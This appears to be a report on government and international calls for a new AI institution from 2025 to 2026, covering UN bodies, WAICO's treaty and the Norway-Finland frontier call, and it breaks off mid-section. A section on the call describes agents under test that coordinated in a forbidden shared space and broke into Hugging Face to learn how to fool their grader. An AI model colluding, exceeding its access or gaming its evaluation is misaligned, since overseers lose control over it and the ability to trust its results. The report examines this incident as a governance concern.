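# Government and international organisation calls for a new international AI institution, 2025–2026

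## Which international AI bodies already exist, and how calls for a new one can be compared

Between July 2025 and December 2026, several governments and international organisations called for a new international institution for artificial intelligence (AI). China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and a group of states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. In September 2026, Norway and Finland launched a call about frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Further calls came at the United Nations and at summits that autumn. The United States government rejects the idea.

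An international institution here means a standing organisation of states with its own mandate and staff. Summits, joint statements and informal networks of agencies do not count. Appeals by experts and former leaders, such as the Global Call for AI Red Lines and The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), are also excluded because they are not government calls.

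States already cooperate on AI through two UN bodies, a network of government testing institutes, a Council of Europe convention and a G7 code of conduct. None of these can inspect an AI company or require it to test a model or hold back a release. The European Union does regulate AI companies under its AI Act, but only for the EU market.

### The UN's panel and its dialogue

A UN advisory body considered an international AI agency before the current round of calls but did not recommend one at that stage. Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023, and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared in September 2024. The members recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and some smaller measures, including a fund and an exchange on technical standards. They wrote that states might need a stronger institution with powers of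 monitoring, verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

The UN carried out the first two recommendations within a year. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, created both the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Leila Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the panel directly to the Advisory Body.

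The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Their job is to synthesise existing research in one annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and in shorter thematic briefs as they see fit. The Panel can describe a danger and compare ways of dealing with it, but it may not tell governments which to choose. Military AI is outside the remit of both bodies, and neither has its own budget. The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support them from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions.

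The consensus of 2025 ended in February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). The US delegate had requested the recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine's narrower reservation concerned the expert Russia had nominated.

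The UN Scientific Panel on AI (2026) followed with a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities and that governments that wait for clear evidence may act too late. Its first full report is due in 2027. On 21 September 2026, the Panel published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel said that three conditions researchers had long warned about were present together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel found that stopping this incident gives no assurance that humans will keep control of more capable agents, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

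The brief gave governments an assessment by experts from every region within months of a serious incident. But the founding resolution gives the Panel no right to demand a company's records or require a repair, and the Panel has no part in deciding what happens next. The Panel also covers a wide range of subjects. A later paper, which the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises, deals with what countries need to benefit from AI, including data and tests in their own languages.

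Governments are meant to discuss such findings at the Global Dialogue, which meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Companies, researchers and civil society also attend. The first session, on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). The outcome was a summary by the two co-chairs. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw "emerging convergence" in four areas: the promise of AI for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation because no government or company can govern AI alone. These areas involve no commitments and are broad enough for almost any government to accept.

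The co-chairs of the second session, in New York in May 2027, are to hold consultations among governments and agree "common understandings" on priorities. These feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The review takes place in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, and states may also decide there whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

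### Testing institutes, a convention and a code

A smaller group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, does technical work on testing. It links government institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator. The United States has remained a member despite its objections to the UN bodies. Its standards agency, NIST (2026), said that the American institute would use the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests"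 and for rigorous measurement.

In July 2026, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside evaluators running tests in which software grades a model's answers. It explains how to define what to measure, choose a suitable benchmark, draw out a model's full ability and keep results comparable. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, or how to interpret results.

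It also leaves out most of what is special about testing agents, which are models that use tools and carry out long tasks on their own. This gap matters because the UN Scientific Panel on AI found two months later that the governance problem is moving from models to agents. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists agents as a priority for the next round of guidance. Even with guidance on agents, the Network would still be a place where institutes agree on methods. It cannot oblige a company to submit a model, and it has not set a capability threshold, meaning an agreed level of dangerous ability at which somebody must act.

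The only treaty among these arrangements is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 and is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, and non-member countries may also join the convention. Each party must adopt or keep laws or other measures that give effect to the convention, graded by how severe and how probable the harm is (Council of Europe, 2024). A conference of the parties reviews how they do so. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and the convention does not cover national defence.

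States also have some choice about how to treat private companies, and their declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* differ. Norway will apply the convention's principles to private actors directly, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". The convention's effect on a company that trains frontier models would depend on national or EU law, and the convention creates no inspectors or common tests.

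The G7's Hiroshima process is lighter still. Leaders of the seven large democracies began it at their 2023 summit in Japan, and that October they issued guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code asks developers to assess risks before and after release, report incidents and protect their models from theft. Since February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation in Paris, has run a reporting framework in which companies answer a common questionnaire about how they follow the code. The OECD publishes the answers, which makes company practices easier to compare. However, companies report on themselves, and nobody tests their models as part of the process. Companies that decline to report face no penalty.

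### Three models from other fields

People who call for a new AI body often compare it to an existing institution. Three institutions recur in these comparisons, and their powers differ considerably.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the model for verification, which means checking by inspection, testing or reporting that a state or company does what it has agreed to do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each state declares what material it holds and where. Inspectors compare the declaration with the plant's records, weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras to detect any movement between visits. They aim to detect in time the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly what a first bomb might take, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.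 Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice. If the agency's board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, because the agency cannot punish anyone itself. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises accept inspection only at sites they offer. The system also depends on nuclear material being scarce and possible to weigh. A trained AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, so an AI version would need to count something else, and advocates usually suggest the specialised chips used for training.

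The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, has no such powers. It does no research of its own and carries out no inspections. Governments agree the outline of a report, volunteer scientists assess the published literature, and outside experts and governments comment on successive drafts. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while the scientists check that each sentence still matches the evidence. The procedure is slow, but afterwards no government can easily disown the findings. The UN's AI Panel has a similar purpose, but its founding resolution provides only for presentations to governments, not for their approval. That should make it faster and more independent but weaken its political backing. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could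 Shape Global Governance* that scientific bodies of this kind lose authority when they fail to balance credibility and political legitimacy. Britain raised a related worry when the Assembly appointed the panel's members. According to the United Nations record, its delegate urged them to agree and publish rules for writing reports and handling disagreement.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the model for standard-setting, which means writing common rules or technical requirements that states or companies are expected to follow. The Chicago Convention of 1944 established it. A council of 36 states adopts technical standards on matters such as pilot licences and airworthiness, and member states write them into national law. A state that cannot meet a standard must notify ICAO of the difference, so that other states know. Since 1999 ICAO has also audited states. Its auditors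 check whether a country's aviation authority has the laws, staff and procedures to supervise its airlines, but they do not audit the airlines themselves. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but other states can put pressure on a country with poor oversight by refusing entry to its airlines. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN Scientific Panel on AI, counts aviation among the fields that learned to manage high-risk systems through incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but warns that such practices may not be enough for more autonomous agents.

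### Statements, signatures and treaties in force

A call for a new body can take several legal forms. A statement or declaration is a political commitment that governments can issue in a day and companies can join, but no court can enforce it.

A state signs a treaty to show that it intends to join, and until it ratifies, it must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose. It consents to be bound by ratifying, usually after a vote in parliament, although states can agree that signature alone is enough. The treaty takes effect only once its own conditions are met, most often a minimum number of ratifications.

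The Council of Europe's convention shows how far apart these stages can be. Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026), including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, followed by a waiting period of at least three months, according to the Wikipedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. By late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed one ratification, by the EU, which is not a member of the Council of Europe. The convention was therefore still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature.

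An organisation can start work before its treaty enters into force. The treaty banning nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and has never entered into force, but its preparatory commission runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations. The UN General Assembly can also create a body inside the UN by resolution, without ratification, as it did with the AI Panel. However, it cannot use a resolution to give such a body binding powers over states or companies.

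### Two measures for comparing the calls

The calls differ so much in kind that a plain list would be misleading. This report therefore compares them on two measures of its own, which no government or organisation uses.

Ambition is how much power a proposal would give a body over states and companies. It has five levels, and the examples from other fields show roughly what each level means.

| Step | What the proposal asks for | Example from another field |
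|---|---|---|
| 1 | Existing bodies cooperate more closely | UN agencies coordinating their work |
| 2 | A new forum, for discussion or for assessing evidence | The IPCC |
| 3 | A body that sets standards | ICAO's technical standards |
| 4 | A body that verifies | IAEA safeguards |
| 5 | A body that can restrict development | The Baruch Plan of 1946, never adopted |

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. It is at the top of the ladder because that authority could have blocked a project, which the IAEA cannot do. The steps vary in size. Moving from the third to the fourth requires states to let outsiders check compliance, which they have historically found much harder than agreeing on a rule.

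Specificity is the number of practical questions, out of six, that a text answers:

- Legal form: would the body be a treaty organisation, part of the UN or something looser?
- Tasks: what would it do?
- Members: who could join, and on what terms?
- Trigger: what event or capability threshold would set it to work?
- Date: by when should it exist or begin?
- Funding: who would pay?

An answer counts even if it is a poor one. For example, the resolution that created the UN's AI Panel specifies the Panel's legal form, tasks, membership, timetable and funding, though the funding is thin. It specifies no trigger because the Panel reports on a fixed schedule. The Panel therefore has five of the six answers and is on the second step of the ladder. A demand for a worldwide power to halt dangerous training runs, with no details of who would hold it or how, would be on the fifth step but have only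 one of the six answers.

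## China's World AI Cooperation Organization, from proposal to signed agreement

Of these calls, only China's has led to a treaty. By the Chinese government's count, the agreement to found WAICO had 29 signatories at first and 38 by November 2026. It takes effect after three ratifications. By early December 2026, China and Russia had announced their consent, but there was no public sign that a third state had, so the agreement was probably not yet in force.

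### From the proposal to the signing

Premier Li Qiang announced the plan for the organization on 26 July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, an annual gathering of companies, researchers and officials in Shanghai. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described it as a counterweight to Western rule-making that would offer developing countries training, research partnerships and shared open-source models. Shanghai was its likely headquarters, but it did not yet have any members or a written agreement.

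China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan along with the proposal. *Development under control*, an article in the Belarusian state newspaper SB News, lists the plan's principles: AI for good, respect for national sovereignty, alignment with development goals, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. The plan's 13 points cover subjects including computing infrastructure, data, energy use and open-source software. China asked countries to assess risks, manage systems according to their risk, develop ways to test and evaluate them, and share information about threats. It also backed the UN's planned scientific panel and dialogue, and wanted established bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union to set technical standards.

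The plan is not binding, but it shows that in 2025 China was willing to put testing and the sharing of threat information on an international agenda. Neither is among the tasks that states gave WAICO a year later.

China had earlier spoken of a body inside the UN. President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, supported discussions within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI. The initiative gives development and security equal weight and calls for consensus through dialogue. China (2025) submitted it again to the UN's commission on science and technology for development on 17 November 2025, almost four months after proposing WAICO, so the government has not disowned the older position. WAICO is a different kind of body because it has its own treaty, and its founders could choose its seat and tasks among themselves without first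 persuading the rest of the General Assembly.

Xi took up the proposal in person at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), which relays the state news agency Xinhua, dates this to the leaders' session of 1 November 2025. Xi described an organisation through which countries would coordinate their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and the agreement later used almost the same wording.

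Public support from other governments came slowly, though Belarus's foreign minister, Maxim Ryzhenkov, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that such an organisation was "extremely necessary", according to SB News. On 17 June 2026, at a press conference on a white paper about global governance, Chinese officials said they were speeding up preparations. But no country formally announced that it would join until the signing ceremony a month later, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting.

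### Signatures, ratifications and legal status

Representatives of 29 states signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) lists among the signatories deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, senior Kremlin official Maxim Oreshkin, and Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs. Brazil sent Esther Dweck, its minister for management and innovation in public services. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony but did not sign, and WAICO is not a UN body.

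Eight more states signed within about two weeks, bringing the total to 37. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). On 9 November the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, gave a total of 38, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). One more state must therefore have signed between August and early November, but Guo did not name it.

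China became the first country to ratify the agreement when the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved it on 6 November. Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) reproduces the one-sentence decision from Xinhua. Foreign outlets also reported the ratification, including Brasil de Fato in *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

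Russia followed twelve days later by a different legal route, a government decree "accepting" the agreement, signed by Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin. *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Kazakov, 2026), a report for the Russian state broadcaster, quotes the decree. The government published it on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). In treaty law, acceptance normally has the same effect as ratification but does not need a vote in parliament. If this applies here, one more consent would bring the agreement into force.

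Nearly all of this chronology comes from government announcements and from state media in China and Russia. That matters little for the signatures and the two consents, because a government is the best authority on what it has signed, but it matters more for descriptions of WAICO's status. China's foreign ministry calls the signatories "founding members", and RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, referred to 29 "member states" the day after the ceremony. Wu's *World AI Conference* (2026), for the state broadcaster CGTN, reported that Xi had announced WAICO's establishment on 17 July. In law, a state that has only signed is not yet a member, and an organisation whose treaty is not in force does not yet exist. Guo's remarks in November fit this reading, since he spoke of the continuing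 preparatory process and of work to put the organisation into practical operation.

### What the agreement provides

The most detailed public account of the agreement is by Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, who goes through it article by article. WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. Article 2 gives it four purposes:

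- to develop and apply AI in a human-centred way and make it available to all;
- to expand international cooperation and create an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI development;
- to narrow the AI divide by making the technology and related services more accessible;
- to address the risks of AI collectively and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy.

Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions. WAICO is to run a platform that matches supply and demand among its members and to help them build skills and infrastructure. It is to "align and coordinate" their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, so that systems work together and governments can share good practice. The remaining functions are scientific cooperation (including on open-source AI), support for global governance that converges with the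 work of the UN, and cooperation with other international organisations.

Most of these tasks concern the spread of AI. Safety is one of WAICO's four purposes, but none of the functions Magliveras lists is a specific safety task, such as testing models or collecting incident reports.

WAICO has a loose role in standards. Its supporters describe that role more strongly than the agreement does. The RCC and SB News both refer to "harmonising" standards, which suggests a single common rule. The agreement refers to aligning and coordinating them, which can mean much less, such as comparing national rules and recommending changes. Magliveras describes no procedure like the International Civil Aviation Organization's for adopting standards and reporting departures from them. He thinks that if WAICO produced binding principles or guidelines, it would need no further treaty. The Council might use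 its powers this way in future, but only if members agreed that they had given it that authority.

*Verification and frontier models.* According to Magliveras, WAICO has no inspectors, no right to demand information from a state or company, and no procedure for dealing with a member that breaks a commitment. It also has no capability threshold, pre-deployment testing or power to delay a release. The agreement puts no duties on AI companies, so WAICO's creation would not change the legal obligations of frontier developers, including those in China.

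#### Organs and voting

WAICO has two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. All members sit on the Council, which makes the decisions and may set up subsidiary bodies. It meets in plenary session once a year and elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The agreement does not define the chairperson's powers, and Magliveras expects the Council to settle them in its rules of procedure.

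The Council needs two-thirds of all members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If all efforts at consensus fail, two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision. Magliveras describes no veto or weighted voting, so under the formal rules China could be outvoted like any other member.

Magliveras calculates that any 13 states could carry a decision in a Council of 29, but the figure should be 14. Two-thirds of 29 is 19.3, so a meeting needs 20 members. Two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so a decision needs 14 votes. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26 and a decision would need 18 votes. In both cases, a little under half of the membership could carry a decision. Even fewer votes would be enough if some members present abstained, because abstentions do not usually count as votes.

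Under these rules, the Council could open with three members and a quorum of two, because three ratifications bring the agreement into force. Magliveras warns that a single vote in favour could then carry a decision, but this would happen only if the other state present abstained, since one vote out of two falls short of two-thirds. A more likely problem is that China and Russia, voting together, would have exactly two-thirds of a three-member Council and could outvote the third state on everything.

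The first members would write the rules of procedure and the financial regulations and agree the scale of contributions. States that ratified late could vote to change these arrangements but would have no say in the original versions. The other signatories therefore have a reason to ratify soon or to ask China to delay the first Council meeting. Magliveras presumes that the organisers hope for nearly simultaneous ratifications, but he sees no guarantee of that and thinks WAICO's future would be in doubt if few states ratified.

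#### Money and membership

Members pay annual contributions on a scale that borrows from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The postal union has ten contribution classes, plus an extra one for the least developed countries. WAICO may also take account of each member's level of development and ability to pay. The agreement does not specify any amounts. Magliveras could not see why the drafters chose this model.

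WAICO can also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from joint projects. The Council must approve each outside contribution, which may not distort the organisation's aims. This safeguard depends on the Council, and during the first phase two or three governments could approve money from companies affected by the AI rules that WAICO coordinates.

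Any state may join. The agreement sets no membership criteria, so a government does not have to accept a safety commitment, pass a law or open its industry to scrutiny. The Council approves applications from states that did not sign at the outset. A member can leave by giving at least a year's written notice, but it still owes any contributions already incurred.

### Who signed and who stayed away

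TNW counts ten African and twelve Asian states among the 29 original signatories, plus Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. That comes to 28, and The Asset, a Hong Kong financial magazine, also names Nicaragua. The breakdown below combines The Asset's list with those of the Chinese foreign ministry and TV BRICS.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
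| East and South-East Asia | China, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and two other South-East Asian states | Brunei, Vietnam |
| Central and South Asia, Middle East | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Iran |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and one other state | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
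| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

The signatories include more than China's closest partners. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa are large democracies that also work with Western governments on technology. Kenya belongs to the international network of AI testing institutes, which does not include China, and Kazakhstan later also signed the September call. South-East Asia is especially well represented. Five of the eleven members of the regional association ASEAN signed on the first day, and Brunei and Vietnam later brought the total to seven.

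Few of the founding signatories rank high in AI capacity. China ranks second in the Global AI Index that the British company Tortoise Media published in December 2025. The Asset points out that the next founding signatories are Malaysia (24th), Brazil (25th) and Russia (29th), and no others are in the top 30. The United States, which ranks first, and Singapore, which ranks third, have not signed. Japan, South Korea, India, Britain, Canada and the members of the European Union did not sign in July either. India's absence is notable because it belongs to BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa.

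The 38 signatories are about a fifth of the UN's 193 members. More than 100 countries sent representatives to the Shanghai conference that opened the day after the signing, so most of those countries had not signed the agreement.

### The case for WAICO

China's argument starts from multilateralism. CGTN (2026), reporting the June press conference, described WAICO as a major step in governance based on "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit", and as a response to calls from the Global South to close the digital and AI divide. Xu (2025), a commentator for the same broadcaster, had called the original proposal "a pivotal step" at a time of deepening divisions in world technology. Both texts come from Chinese state media, so they show how China wants others to see the organisation rather than how it will work.

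The complaint behind the argument has some substance. The G7, which has no developing country among its members, wrote its own code of conduct for AI developers, and Kenya is the only African member of the network of testing institutes. Governments such as those of Tajikistan and Mozambique have had little say in either. They do have a place in the UN's panel and dialogue, but these bodies have no budget of their own and cannot pay for computing power or training. WAICO would at least have a regular income and an explicit duty to help members build capacity.

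Several signatories had practical reasons of this kind. Kirill Zalessky, the Belarusian communications minister, said that membership would let the country help shape the international agenda and take part in joint projects. An unnamed Asian diplomat told Reuters, as reported by TNW, that China had been "making inroads" in South-East Asia by helping countries build AI capacity, and that it presents itself as speaking for those left behind in the AI race. Speaking for those left behind is about image as much as substance, but the help with AI capacity helps to explain why so many ASEAN states signed.

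At the July conference, according to SB News, Xi pledged 5,000 places on AI courses over five years for specialists from developing countries, along with international cooperation centres and an AI weather-warning system in 30 countries. The training offer is modest, at 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight for each of the 134 countries in the G77, the UN's main group of developing states. The pledges are China's own, and it could carry them out without WAICO.

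Open-source AI is the more important offer. At the UN's Global Dialogue in the week before the signing, Chinese officials presented the country's low-cost open models as a public good that could reduce inequality, while American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. A country that downloads an open model can run and adapt it without asking the developer for continued access. But the country still needs chips, electricity and trained staff, and it inherits the developer's training choices.

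SB News goes further and cites China's chip exports as proof of its openness. They reached $177 billion in the first half of 2026, up 96% on a year earlier. But export sales don't show whether WAICO would share technology on fair terms.

One objection to the multilateral argument is that WAICO began as one government's project. China proposed it, hosted the signing and will host the headquarters. Magliveras, who is otherwise fairly sympathetic to a new organisation, calls it multilateral in nature but "devised and so far executed by one state". More ratifications would weaken this objection. So would a chairperson, senior staff and budget that came largely from other members, but WAICO had none of these by early December.

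### The case against, and how far it holds

#### Chinese influence over the rules

Critics worry that WAICO will promote Chinese rules and products. Magliveras cites an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which suggests that China will use the organisation's work to influence UN discussions. He also reports a Russian expert council's suggestion that WAICO may be an offshoot of BRICS, whose leaders issued a statement on AI governance in 2025.

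Defenders can point to the voting rules. China has one vote, the Council must seek consensus before voting, and the chair should rotate among regions. Members can also sign other agreements, as Kazakhstan did, and leave after a year.

Formal equality does not remove the concern about China's influence, because much of that influence would probably lie outside the vote. China is the only signatory with an AI industry near the front of the field. A platform that matches supply and demand would therefore mostly match Chinese suppliers with buyers elsewhere, and work on making systems compatible would tend to start from the Chinese systems already in use. A small country could benefit from this and still find it expensive to change supplier later. Whether this amounts to undue influence depends largely on things the agreement leaves open, including China's share of the budget, who runs the Secretariat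 and whether suppliers from non-member states may use the platform.

#### Overlap with the UN

WAICO's aims resemble the agenda of the UN's Global Dialogue, which nearly every state can attend. China has already pursued AI capacity-building inside the UN, where the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on it by consensus in July 2024. A second forum on the same subjects could stretch the small delegations of the poor countries it is meant to help.

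China's reply is in the agreement, which commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to convergence with the UN's work on AI. Magliveras gives a stronger reply, arguing that a new organisation fills a gap because the UN initiatives cannot lead to binding rules and nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. He asks whether WAICO might one day take part in the Global Dialogue in its own right, and whether its work might become an important basis for a legal instrument if the UN's scientific panel had to draft one.

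The first is plausible, since international organisations often attend each other's meetings. The second would require a new mandate for the panel, whose reports may not prescribe policy. The larger problem is that WAICO does not clearly fill the gap Magliveras identifies. Its listed functions, like those of the Dialogue, are about consensus and cooperation. A binding rule among its members would also not apply to the United States, Europe, Japan or India.

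#### Weak safety powers

As it stands, WAICO would do little about the dangers of frontier models. Its founders gave it a general purpose of addressing risks but no way to find out what developers are building or to respond to what it finds.

Supporters could answer that organisations often begin with cooperation and acquire stronger powers once members trust them. The Council can create subsidiary bodies, and one might collect incident reports or compare tests. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a partial precedent, since it began comprehensive safeguards only in the 1970s, more than a decade after it opened. But its statute authorised safeguards from the beginning, and states later agreed to let it use that power much more widely. According to Magliveras, WAICO's agreement contains no equivalent power, so inspection would probably require an amendment or a separate treaty.

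Even if the Council acquired such power, WAICO's membership would limit it. The organisation has no reach over the leading American AI companies, and China is the only signatory with developers close to them in capability. Inspections would therefore fall almost entirely on Chinese companies, and China has little reason to accept that burden if its main competitor does not share it. Guo said in November that the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, and he did not mention controls on advanced models.

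## The call by Norway and Finland to explore an institution for frontier AI

On 21 September 2026, two months after the WAICO signing, leaders from Norway, Finland and 18 other countries joined the president of the European Commission in publishing an appeal for control of frontier models, a subject WAICO's founders had left aside. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is about a page long. It asks companies to test their most advanced models before release, governments to share standards and incident reports, and UN member states to explore a new institution. By 25 September, 26 countries had signed, but neither the United States nor China was among them. The call is a political statement and creates no legal duties.

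### How the call came about

One of the events behind the call was the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) describes it using OpenAI's statement and a review by METR and Redwood Research, two American groups that study risks from advanced AI. OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. To measure their full ability, it had left off some of the safeguards that its released products have. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they began to exchange messages in a shared space that was off limits to them.

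About 1,200 agents joined this space, and about 700 took part in the attack. They were looking for ways to fool the software that graded the test, and the reviewers concluded that the main purpose of the break-in was to find out how the grading worked. The agents divided up work that none of them could have done alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

The leaders write that AI systems have recently bypassed the safeguards on tests, exploited security flaws and broken into real systems. All three details fit the July incident, though the leaders do not name OpenAI or Hugging Face.

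Warnings from inside the AI companies influenced Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, more directly. In July, researchers at AI companies wrote in an open letter that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to deliberately set the pace of frontier AI progress. Fortune (2026) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. One of their main worries was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over much of the work of designing and training their successors. If the systems had goals that their developers did not intend, each generation could pass the problem on to the next.

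In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI also voiced concern. Støre told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. The warnings prompted him to phone leaders abroad, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026).

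The idea of a joint appeal came up about a week before the launch, at a dinner of European leaders about the Arctic in Rovaniemi, northern Finland. Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, agreed there to lead an initiative on AI. Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026) describes a week of hectic telephone calls to collect signatures. Støre also spoke to UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who welcomed the plan, and flew to Canada the day before the launch to discuss it with Prime Minister Mark Carney. Having only a week to agree a text among 20 governments probably helps to explain why they settled so little about the institution.

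The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the Hugging Face incident on the day of the launch. In a statement on that week's events, the president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, noted the Panel's warning that current safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). The brief supported the leaders' case but came out too late to have prompted the call. An earlier warning from the Panel may have contributed. In June, it said AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to a UN timeline on un.dk.

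Støre and Stubb launched the call as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Their launch statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), mentions the recent warnings from researchers and company heads and cites Guterres's view that uncontrolled AI is one of three existential risks to humanity, along with the climate and inequality crises. Stubb said countries could compete, cooperate or hold back, and that cooperation was the right choice. Støre said the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them.

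The leaders repeat the concern, raised in many of the warnings, that AI development could outpace the ability to manage its risks, but none of their three requests is about the speed of development.

### What companies should do

The leaders want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous abilities before its release. The leaders say qualified outside evaluators should have "sufficient access" to assess the risks.

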